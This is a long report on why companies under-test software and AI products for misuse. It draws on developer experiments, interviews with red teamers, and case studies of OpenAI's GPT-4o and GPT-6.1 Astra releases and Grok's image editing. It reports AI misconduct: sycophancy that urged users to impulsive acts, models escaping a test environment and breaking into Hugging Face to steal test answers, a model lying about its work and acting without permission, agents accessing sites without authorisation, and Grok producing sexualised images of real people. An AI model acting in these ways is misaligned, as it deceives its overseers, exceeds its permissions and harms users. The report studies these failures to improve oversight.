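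On this account, adversarial thinking comes more from having seen many things go wrong than from a special mindset. Two incidents from the experiments are consistent with this. The only uninstructed reviewer who spotted the logged password worked at a bank whose staff received warning emails about sensitive data in logs. One of the Bonn students said he would have stored the passwords securely without being told, because a colleague had suffered the consequences of insecure storage.

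Developers don't seem to learn the same lesson from years of ordinary programming. They can spend ten years building features that work without ever having to attack one. Among the freelancers, Naiakshina and colleagues found that years of Java experience had no effect on security scores, and that having stored passwords before had no significant effect. Braz and colleagues found that years in professional development had no significant effect on whether developers detected either flaw. Samples of this size can miss moderate effects, so experience may still help somewhat.

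This also means that the two explanations are related. If a company never asks its developers to look for attacks, they get no practice in finding them, and after a few years they lack the skill as well.

### Coding assistants move the problem

Developers now give much of their programming to AI coding assistants, which write code from plain-language instructions. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers, then watched 14 of them work with an assistant running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers chose among three tasks: adding a function that updates a user's profile, setting up a new project, or fixing a program that mixed up people's uploaded files. Each task had security implications that its description did not mention.

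None of the 14 mentioned security in their first instruction to the assistant, even though they had just discussed it at length in the interview. (One passage of the paper puts the number at 12 of 14.) Only two later caught a problem the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the new profile function accepted the user ID in a request without checking it, so anyone could have changed anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it named a type of attack he hadn't considered.

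Bappy and colleagues conclude that assistants shift security work from prevention to reaction. Developers who thought about security used to do so while writing the code. Now they tend to leave it until they review the assistant's code, when they are often in a hurry. Several participants said they did this themselves. One said, "I become lazy with AI tools", and added that he no longer read the code line by line.

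The study can't show that assistants caused the change, because no comparable group worked without one. The Bonn students wrote their code before such tools existed and left security out just as thoroughly. Experiments comparing developers with and without an assistant have had mixed results. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) cites one in which developers with an assistant were more likely to write insecure code. It also cites one that used low-level tasks in C and found no significant difference. In the paper's own tests, all seven tools produced code with vulnerabilities, but those tools included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, and current models are much more capable.

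An assistant clearly puts the developer in a position like that of the freelancers' client, who describes the functions they want, tries out the result and sees that it works. A developer who doesn't mention security depends on the assistant to think of it. Better models will probably do so more often, at least for standard problems such as password storage. A developer who does ask can get a useful answer with very little effort, as the participant who asked about remaining concerns discovered. According to Bappy and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that security prompts and warnings reduced developers' use of insecure code from an assistant. A plain request had much the same effect on human reviewers.

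Seniority didn't predict who would catch a problem. The participant who noticed the profile flaw had about a year and a half of professional experience, and more senior developers missed it. Only two of the 14 participants succeeded, so this evidence is anecdotal, but it agrees with the larger studies, in which years of experience made little difference. The artificial setting may also have made everyone less careful. One developer said he was satisfied with the assistant's output for the research but wouldn't have been in his actual job.

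### How far the experiments apply to real products

An obvious weakness of this evidence is its use of students building a pretend social network. They know that no real user will suffer, and they have less experience than professional developers. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022), in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, argue that such samples are still useful for relative questions. Students are a reasonable guide to whether asking for security makes a difference, because it did so among students, freelancers and company developers, but they are a poor guide to how many passwords a professional would store safely. The researchers also repeated the freelancer study while openly describing it as research, and found no significant effect of the deception. That weakens the objection that people behave differently when they know they are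 being studied, though only for this task.

The code-review experiment has a different problem, because 357 of the 522 people who opened it left before the end. If people with little interest in security were more likely to leave when the instructions mentioned it, the groups that received the request would have ended up with reviewers who were more interested in security, and the effect would look larger than it was. It is somewhat reassuring that the remaining groups had similar levels of experience. Selective quitting would also have to be very common to raise the result from 3% to 46%.

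Participants who hear that a study is about security also learn what the researchers will judge. This distorts laboratory results, but asking developers in a company to look for attacks would have to work in much the same way, because they also attend to what somebody will check. However, each participant in these experiments received only one request, for one short task. Nobody measured whether the request would have the same effect the hundredth time, or under a deadline.

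These experiments differ from AI features most in the kind of problem they pose. Password storage has a textbook solution, and both flaws in the review task appear in public lists of known weaknesses, so a developer who remembers to look can find the solution online in minutes. Someone testing a refund chatbot has no standard function to import and has to invent the false story about the manager's approval, or think of the man who wants his former partner's address. A plain request would take almost no effort and would probably still get the shoe shop's developers to try some attacks. But it would achieve less than it did with passwords, and the shop would need somebody who had seen a forged conversation history before to think of forging one.

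## What AI product teams say about testing for misuse

In the experiments on ordinary developers, a single request to look for security problems changed what people did. Many people who build AI products have already been asked to look, including those whose job is to attack the product and those who have to deal with the problems found. Researchers' interviews with both groups suggest that a request achieves little if the team has no time to fix what it finds or no authority to change the design.

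### Ranking risks at IBM

Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM for *The Perils of Agency* (2026). All of them worked on AI agents. The shoe shop's refund chatbot would be a simple example of an agent.

Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire about which risks applied to their product. The researchers picked five of the relevant risks at random, and the developer ranked them by importance on a shared online board and explained the order. Ranking required developers to put one risk last and say why, which reveals more than asking whether security matters, because almost anyone will agree that it does.

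The second task was a bow-tie analysis. In the middle of a diagram, the developer wrote a risk that their team had tried to reduce. On one side they listed its causes and the preventive controls that might stop each one, and on the other its consequences and the protective controls that might limit the damage. For the shoe shop, the risk could be a refund to a customer who has no right to one. A forged conversation history is one cause, and keeping the history on the shop's own server is a preventive control. Lost money is a consequence, and a daily limit on refunds is a protective control.

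In the ranking task, developers mostly prioritized risks that threatened the product's success. Fourteen considered whether a risk would make the agent worse at its job, 13 whether it would put users off, and 12 how badly the agent might fail once in use. Eleven considered the fines or legal trouble that could come from breaking a regulation. One developer gave a low rank to the risk that the agent would exploit users' trust, because that was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

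Attacks could rank high on this basis, since an agent that leaks a client's data is also a bad product. Ten developers worried that their agents exposed connected systems to damage, and one team's security colleagues had caught its agent "trying to find and delete root folder". Developers paid much less attention to harms further from the product, such as lost jobs. Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar gap in what companies tell their investors.

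### What competes with a safeguard

The developers also explained why their teams put safeguards off or avoided them. One person could give several reasons.

| Reason | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Engineering cost | 22 |
| The risk belonged to somebody else | 15 |
| The agent would perform worse | 12 |
| Other business priorities | 10 |
| Time pressure | 9 |
| Extra computing time and cost | 6 |
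| Another team had different priorities | 6 |

Each figure is the number of people who brought up a subject in an interview of about an hour. The 13 who didn't mention engineering cost may have faced it too.

The figures are also about safeguards, not adversarial testing. But a test reduces harm only if the team acts on the result, so expensive safeguards weaken the case for testing.

Engineering cost came up more than twice as often as time pressure, although the two overlap because most of a safeguard's cost is engineers' time. Each safeguard adds parts, such as rules about which tools the agent may call, to a system that already has many. The cost continues after launch because somebody has to update the controls as attackers invent new prompt injections.

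The 15 developers who considered a risk outside their responsibility often had a reason, such as several teams building parts of the same agent. One developer's agent depended on another team's tool, which had a vulnerability that was "not a priority" for that team, so the developer's team had to work around it. Another developer said, "I'm the tech guy", and left regulatory concerns to the organisation.

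### Safeguards that make an agent less useful

An agent is useful because it can act without asking, use many tools and handle requests that nobody planned for. An attacker can exploit all of these abilities, so a safeguard often works by taking some of them away. "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is," one of the IBM developers said. Fifteen of the developers had limited how freely their agents adapted to new situations, for example by giving them a fixed sequence of steps. Eight had restricted the agent's tools or how it used them, and seven had required a person's approval.

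Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot pays 1,000 refunds a week and ten of them go to fraudsters. If an employee had to approve every refund, the shop might catch most of the ten, but the employee would have to read 1,000 requests and 990 honest customers would wait. The manager would see the wages and the complaints in the first week, while the prevented thefts would be hard to count. A manager in a hurry can easily decide to launch without the approval step and add it if fraud turns up.

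One compromise is to ask for approval only for amounts above £50. Some developers made their agents' actions reversible, but this doesn't work for every action. Others had a second model check the first. Seventeen of the 35 worried that controls were inconsistent, often because the controls themselves relied on generative models. One called such a check "another point of failure". Ten also said they lacked good ways to assess the risks. A team that can't measure what a safeguard achieves will struggle to justify the resulting loss of performance.

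Some developers, however, ranked a risk higher because nobody fully understood how to prevent it, and lower when the fix looked straightforward. That order is sensible as long as the team eventually makes the straightforward fixes too, but a ranking can't show whether it does.

IBM may do better than most companies. It has an AI ethics board and its own tools for AI governance, and Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had already worked on agent risks. Companies without these advantages probably face the same obstacles, though perhaps in different proportions. The study also depended on IBM, where an internal committee approved it on condition that the researchers not collect details such as age and gender. The lead author, who did all the interviews, worked at IBM Research at the time, and so did the three people who coded the transcripts, although they discussed the coding with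 researchers outside the company. Employees talking to a colleague may leave out the worst stories, such as a manager overruling a test result.

### Testing after the design is fixed

*Organization Matters* (2025), by Ren, Cheon and Li, draws on interviews with 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming generative AI. They included in-house testers, testers from outside firms, engineers who tested part-time, a product manager and five university researchers. Eleven described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release.

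At that point a tester can still get small things changed. If the shoe shop's chatbot accepts a false story about a manager's approval, a developer can reword its instructions the same afternoon. But the tester may find that no wording prevents this, and that the shop has to move its refund rules into ordinary code. That change is easy to plan for at the design stage, but in the week before launch it means rebuilding the link to the payment system and repeating the quality tests. If that took six weeks, the company in the earlier example would lose $1.8m in profit, more than the $1.1m cost of the whole test.

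Ren and colleagues attribute managers' resistance partly to sunk costs, the money already spent on the design. But even a manager who ignored that money would have a reason to resist, because the change has become more expensive. The timing of the test therefore causes some of the opposition that testers blame on their managers' attitudes.

The researchers call it organisational resistance when a red team finds a serious weakness and people in the organisation refuse or delay the change that would fix it. The clearest case came from a tester at an outside firm whose team attacked weather-prediction software. The team first got the system to produce reports of invented weather disasters, with some entertaining details. The leadership liked these and thought they could use them to promote the product on social media. The testers also got in through a back door and paused the weather sensors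 that fed the AI system. The defenders could not fix this because the weakness lay in the system's architecture. The leadership was furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said, referring to the defenders by their usual name in such exercises.

This is one person's recollection, and it isn't clear who gave the order, because the paper attributes the anger to the leadership in one passage and to the client in another. But a tester at another outside firm told a similar story. On the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win because this would "avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". Both testers' employers needed to keep their clients, and Anderson saw the same weakness in evaluations that vendors pay for.

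A third participant tested an app for trying on make-up and clothes virtually. The app did not initially meet the standards for Apple's App Store, which put a lot of pressure on everyone. She said there was a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. But the director could not resolve this conflict by telling the testers to stop, because Apple could still reject the app.

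### Tests that find too little

The researchers use the term "organisational inertia" for a different failure, in which a red team finds few problems because of how the organisation has set up its work. One participant said that testers who know how a model was trained tend to look for the flaws that this training suggests, and so try attacks the defenders have prepared for. Another team's manager told it to use its imagination and avoid attacks already documented online, since the engineers "would have fixed it already", but nobody seems to have checked whether they had. An unskilled fraudster would probably try those documented attacks first.

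In organisational mediocracy (the researchers' spelling), a company accepts that it has problems but fixes only the worst, usually to avoid trouble with regulators. An engineer at an online retailer said her company would not be the least compliant firm, but "we'll aim to be the second least". She said safety violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single her company out.

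Official lists can encourage this attitude. An expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether it would repeat any of them. At a social media company, a team of four divided up a similar list, and each member watched for their share of the words. Tests like these would not reveal a leaked address.

Resistance leads managers to cut tests short or overrule them. When the problem is inertia or mediocracy, tests run their full length but don't cover obvious abuse.

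The sample limits how far these findings generalize. More than half the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and some were recruited through other participants, so many of the accounts may come from a few groups of people who know each other. The keyword lists also reflect China's content rules, and companies under other rules may aim for a different minimum.

### The cost to the person who objects

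Junior staff often have to tell the product team that its launch should wait. In one project in the Chinese study, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

For the American study *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. In the paper, "ethics" includes security as well as fairness and privacy. The study predates most of today's AI features, but its account of launches resembles newer ones. Product managers controlled the time and money, and colleagues were usually friendly until a recommendation threatened the launch date. Companies judged staff by launches and by figures such as revenue or monthly users, so employees who delayed a product to examine a possible harm put their own promotion at risk.

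One interviewee, Sam (the names are pseudonyms), said that being loud about slowing things down was "a risky thing to do". Another, Dave, started his company's AI ethics work but left after realising that if a problem surfaced close to launch, he would be the one who had to raise the alarm, with nothing to protect him. Several interviewees said that people from marginalised groups often felt this pressure more strongly.

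Objectors also faced a high standard of proof. One intern's job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw evidence that was strong enough.

Frequent reorganisations made things worse, because people without formal authority relied on personal relationships to get anything done. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

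Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% said they had made recommendations that were not put into practice. An auditor could say this after a single such case, so the figure doesn't show how often recommendations are ignored.

The researchers approached more than 150 people. Many refused, citing non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers, and four of the 25 who took part would not let the interviewer record them. It's hard to say how this affected the results, because people with the worst stories may have signed the strictest agreements, but people with a grievance may also be the most willing to talk.

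Studies of this kind also get their accounts of overruled warnings mainly from the people who gave them, and a manager might reply that the finding was minor or the tester alarmist. Ali and colleagues did interview one director, who said his company was "well-managed" and that he had never needed its fairness team, although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He can't speak for all directors, and the reasons managers give each other for going ahead are still largely missing from this research.

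### More specialists, the same deadlines

A few years ago, many teams had no adversarial testers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports on 28 organisations, all of which said that securing their AI systems was important. Only six, all of them large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to work on attacks on machine learning. One respondent bought machine learning as a service and expected the supplier to make it robust.

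For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, to investigate why this testing is skipped. Almost none had tested their models against attack before release, or considered doing so, and none monitored them for attacks afterwards. Their work rarely required them to learn about such attacks, and the main sources of information were research papers. They didn't know how to judge whether their own systems were at risk. Their companies also kept security staff and machine-learning staff apart, without making clear who was responsible for defending a model. Several participants thought of security and machine learning as entirely separate fields.

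These people built models that predict or classify, for tasks such as forecasting sales. An attacker might alter a photograph slightly so that such a model mislabels it. Now that anyone can try to talk a chatbot into giving a refund, not knowing that attacks exist is a less convincing explanation for skipping tests than it was in 2023.

Later research shows progress. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published up to August 2025. In the early studies, staff checked for unfair results on their own initiative or discovered them by accident. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, established procedures for fairness testing and internal review boards. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

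Part of this change may come from who was available to interview. Once companies create a job called "AI ethics specialist", researchers can recruit people who hold it, and those people will describe formal procedures even if the typical company has none. One study in the review avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. They did see a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, but this shift in attitudes may not have changed what companies test.

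Complaints about resources hardly changed over the same years. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies put responsible AI work behind other development. Responsible AI teams were badly understaffed. They often had to fit into schedules and budgets set by product teams, so some checked for bias only superficially. Leaders pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had the most trouble, since many were struggling to survive and had no specialists. Companies seem to have hired people and written procedures without giving either much influence over release dates.

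The review covers much more than adversarial testing. Most of its studies concern fairness, transparency or privacy in older kinds of AI, and a company with an excellent fairness procedure may never have had a tester try to steal a refund. Only nine of the papers included participants from Asia, so the Chinese interviews are a useful addition. Most of the reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all of them had published studies that qualified for the review, so they were partly assessing their own field's work.

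### What people say would help

Participants in several of these studies wanted reviewers or testers to join projects earlier, which is reasonable given the cost of late changes. Regulation also comes up repeatedly. Eleven of the IBM developers treated it as a reason to act on a risk, and Deng and colleagues found that staff used the prospect of new rules to win money and support, sometimes before the rules were in force. But the retailer that aimed to be second worst was also responding to regulation. A rule can get testing funded, but if it requires only a list of banned words, the company may test for nothing else. Deng and colleagues similarly warn that companies may set up committees and fill in documents without changing their products.

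How well these remedies work is much less certain. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show that testers want to join projects earlier, and why, but not how many abuses they would then prevent. A remedy can also prove less effective than it sounds, as the code-review checklists did.

Comparing companies that test early with companies that test late wouldn't show whether early testing itself makes products harder to misuse, because companies that test early probably have more careful managers too. In a fair trial, a random half of 40 product teams might each get a tester at the design stage, and outsiders would attack all 40 products before launch. Few companies would agree to this, and one that did could still refuse to publish the results.

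Direct observation is nearly as rare. Only three of the 161 papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work. Most of the rest rely on what people remember and choose to share, often about a launch that went badly.

The shortage of experiments is partly due to what Deng and colleagues chose to review. They left out research on general software practice, including any experiments on security in ordinary programs, and papers that evaluated a tool without studying its intended users.

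## OpenAI's GPT-4o: tests cut short and testers' doubts overruled

Interview studies rarely capture how managers discuss a tester's doubts days before a launch, but OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published its own account of one such decision. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, although some of its testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. It withdrew the update within days. A year earlier, staff had complained that safety tests were rushed before GPT-4o's first release. In September 2026, however, test results led the company to drop a model it had been about to launch.

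### One week of tests in May 2024

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as helping people build biological weapons. It then set up a "preparedness" procedure for catastrophic risks, and GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to use it. According to a Washington Post report of July 2024, reprinted in the Sun Journal, testers squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the newspaper's three anonymous sources said.

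Employees had expected the model to pass. What dismayed many of them was that the company treated the procedure as an afterthought.

OpenAI disputed this. A member of the preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he admitted the timing was "squeezed". In April he had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed in advance and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

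The fallback plan was reasonable, because a company with a tested version in reserve can set the date of its launch party and still let the test results decide what it launches. But the plan would work only if a week was long enough to find a serious problem, and a test that is too short will usually find nothing. The advisers due to review the results had also been warned that they would have little time. OpenAI's spending on evaluators suggests that the obstacle to longer testing was the delay rather than the expense.

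The preparedness team concluded "Let's not do it again", and the spokesperson said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

### From months to days

Nine months later the Financial Times reported that testing periods had become much shorter. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the newspaper they now had "just days" for evaluations that would once have taken several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* noted that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. The word "reckless" in that headline came from one of the current testers.

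OpenAI responded that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, which could explain some of the change. A program can run thousands of known attacks against a model overnight, so a shorter test may cover the same list. Automation helps less with inventing new attacks or noticing behaviour that nobody thought to list.

METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, complained publicly that it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini compared with an earlier model, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, so a hurried test can understate a model's abilities. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. It also told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about their safety practices,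 that outside testers of o3 had received early versions as well as the final candidates for launch. Early access gives testers more time, but their findings may no longer hold for the version released to the public.

### The update that flattered its users

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and 500 million used it every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

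The longer account allows a fairly complete reconstruction of the decision:

1. Developers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.
2. The new model did well in offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions that developers put to a model before the public uses it. These covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness.
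3. Expert testers spent time talking to the model, a step the company calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.
4. The safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. None of the evaluations for release tracked flattery, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.
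5. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version, and they seemed to like it.
6. OpenAI then had to choose between the good figures and the testers' unease. It chose the figures, and released the update on 24 and 25 April.
7. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

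OpenAI has since said the release was "the wrong call". The company overruled its testers' doubts, which were vague, but it had also failed to test for flattery, an obvious problem. The tests that could block a launch covered misuse by malicious users, whereas the people at risk from flattery had no bad intentions. Red teaming might have helped, but OpenAI reserved it for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, so a change of personality probably didn't qualify. A tester could simply have posed as someone about to resign in a rage and checked whether the model encouraged them.

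### Why the A/B test won the argument

An A/B test compares two versions of a product by giving each to a different group of users. In an invented example (OpenAI did not publish its own figures), 10,000 people rate one answer each from the old model, another 10,000 rate one each from the new model, and the share of thumbs-up rises from 70% to 72%. If people liked the two versions equally, a gap that large would appear by chance less than once in 500 tests. A manager can present that result, compare it with the figure for the last update, and point to it afterwards if the launch goes badly.

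A tester who says that the model feels off has nothing comparable to offer. That impression has no measurable margin of error, and no one has agreed in advance how much unease should stop a launch. The tester is also asking colleagues to withhold something that users apparently want. The high standard of proof that Ali and colleagues described is especially hard for this kind of objection to meet.

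Yet the A/B test measured whether people liked the answers when they read them, which was a narrower question than the one the meeting had to decide. Flattery tends to raise that score. Nor was the test an independent check, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and, among other measures, to judge it. Training had pushed the model towards whatever earned approval, so it was likely to score well whether or not it had improved.

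Averages also hide rare harms. If one user in 1,000 is in a state where encouragement to act on impulse would be dangerous, a test group of 10,000 would include about ten such users. All ten could have disastrous conversations and the average would barely move, especially if some gave a thumbs-up. At the same rate, 500 million weekly users would include 500,000 such people.

The managers' decision may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. OpenAI did not say how many testers were uneasy, or how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If testers complain about every update, a manager has reason to discount their complaints. A company could estimate how often testers' doubts prove right by having them write down before each launch what they expect to go wrong, then checking a month later.

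Commercial pressure explains less about this update than about the May 2024 launch. The previous GPT-4o was already in service and OpenAI considered the update fairly subtle, so a week's delay would probably have done little commercial harm.

### What OpenAI promised to change

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to:

- treat hallucination (confident false statements), deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good;
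- add evaluations of sycophancy to the release process;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- let volunteers try some models in an early "alpha" phase;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more closely whether models follow its published principles;
- announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

The promise about blocking launches has the best evidence, because deception was one of the two problems that stopped a model in September 2026. For several of the other promises, outsiders have little beyond the company's word. They can read release notes, but they can't see how much a tester's opinion now counts in a launch meeting. The promise of more testing time in 2024 is a reason for caution, since the eight people who spoke to the Financial Times described having less.

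### The release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI halted several things in 2026. The background was an incident in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a stronger model that it had not released escaped from a closed test environment. They then broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal test answers. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have crossed a line at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development.

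| 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| August | Reinforcement learning (training by feedback) on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run of such training, until further notice | To let work on safeguards catch up with what the models could do |
| Late September | Training of its most advanced models | Agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation |
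| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model deceived users and acted without permission more than its predecessor |

OpenAI said in its newsletter that the August measures were "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) that the September training pause was to last until the company was confident it had additional safeguards.

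Only the last of the three was a release gate in the ordinary sense. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, Zeff (2026) explained the decision, drawing on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was not always honest about what it had done. It would also continue without asking the user, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called the decision a delay, but Zeff reported that OpenAI would shift to making later models safer, which suggests that this version will not be released.

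A safety check can therefore stop a release, even when a more capable model is days or weeks from launch. It is less clear why the check worked this time. OpenAI may have had little to lose by stopping, because its customers already had something new. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two further models the week before, as Gangwar noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also had an alternative in both GPT-4o cases. In April 2025 it could simply have left the existing model running, but it released the update anyway.

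The form of the evidence had changed more. In 2025 testers had a feeling to set against a favourable number. In 2026 the safety staff had test results showing that the new model was worse than the old one on deception. The company had already said that deception could block a launch, so nobody had to argue in the meeting about whether it counted.

Public attention had also made mistakes more damaging for OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, the company could have been badly hurt if a model known to act without permission had done so in a customer's accounts. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Companies were under pressure to answer for how their models could be abused, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls for the industry to slow down. In the earlier inequality, the company's expected share of the loss had gone up. If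 public attention mattered most, the gate may weaken once that attention moves elsewhere. A single case isn't enough to separate the effect of public attention from that of the better test results.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, several academics welcomed the halt. Fazl Barez of Oxford said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process, and Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's pointed out that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's safety standard is high or this model was unusually bad. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) also agreed with the decision but objected to a private company making it.

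The halt concerned how the model behaved when left to work alone. It is less informative about weaknesses that need an attacker, and OpenAI had released its Atlas browser knowing that prompt injection was unsolved. A check before release also comes too late for some dangers, since one of the models that attacked Hugging Face had never been released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues from this incident that outsiders who see only the final version shortly before launch will miss problems that arise earlier in development. Apollo is paid to test AI models and has since taken on the wider role it recommends, but the incident does support its point.

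### Outside assessors inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Ten days later the company set out principles for outside assessment, including that it should have time to fix problems before findings were published, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

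Earlier arrangements of this kind were looser. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June with an informal understanding that OpenAI would review METR's text only for confidential material. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight.

The new agreements are more explicit. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish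 it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

Critics said these arrangements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Testers' doubts before a launch would probably appear in those messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called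 the September promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published terms. Its staff have six weeks of access from early December to review how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect deception and similar behaviour. The review addresses a weakness close to the one in April 2025, when the evaluations looked good because none covered the problem. Transluce takes no payment, which removes one common reason for outside testers to be lenient with a client. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

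Under the terms, Transluce cannot stop a release or publish results about models that exist only inside the company, which are the ones that matter before a launch. If its staff found a serious flaw in one of these models, they could report it to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Transluce could not tell the public, so the people it warned would decide whether to delay the release.

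## Grok's image editing: warnings before a foreseeable abuse

In April 2025 OpenAI's testers had only a vague unease to weigh against a favourable A/B test. Staff at X, the social network Elon Musk bought in 2022, warned their managers much more specifically that AI tools on the site could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, which might break the law. The tools came from xAI, Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers requests in public on X. In December 2025 the companies let anyone with an X account edit pictures with Grok. Within days users were making hundreds of thousands of sexualised images of real people, some of whom appeared to be children.

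### Looser rules in 2025

The fullest account of what happened before the launch is *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin published in February 2026. It draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of whom would talk only anonymously.

In the spring of 2025 xAI asked the staff who help train Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and other disturbing content. Musk left his post in the US government in May and was soon constantly at xAI's offices. Grok was then dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app rankings. According to two of the Post's sources, Musk championed a new measure in meeting after meeting: "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to the chatbot. xAI released flirtatious AI "companions" and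 gave them written instructions to use emotional and sexual prompts to keep people chatting.

xAI originally advised staff to skip sexual material when they labelled Grok's output, so that the model would not learn to produce it, but that advice was gone by the summer. Starting that spring, one person who worked on the image generator often saw users ask Grok to undress somebody, and estimated that it complied about 90% of the time. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that in August xAI added a "Spicy Mode" to Grok's own website, which let users generate adult content.

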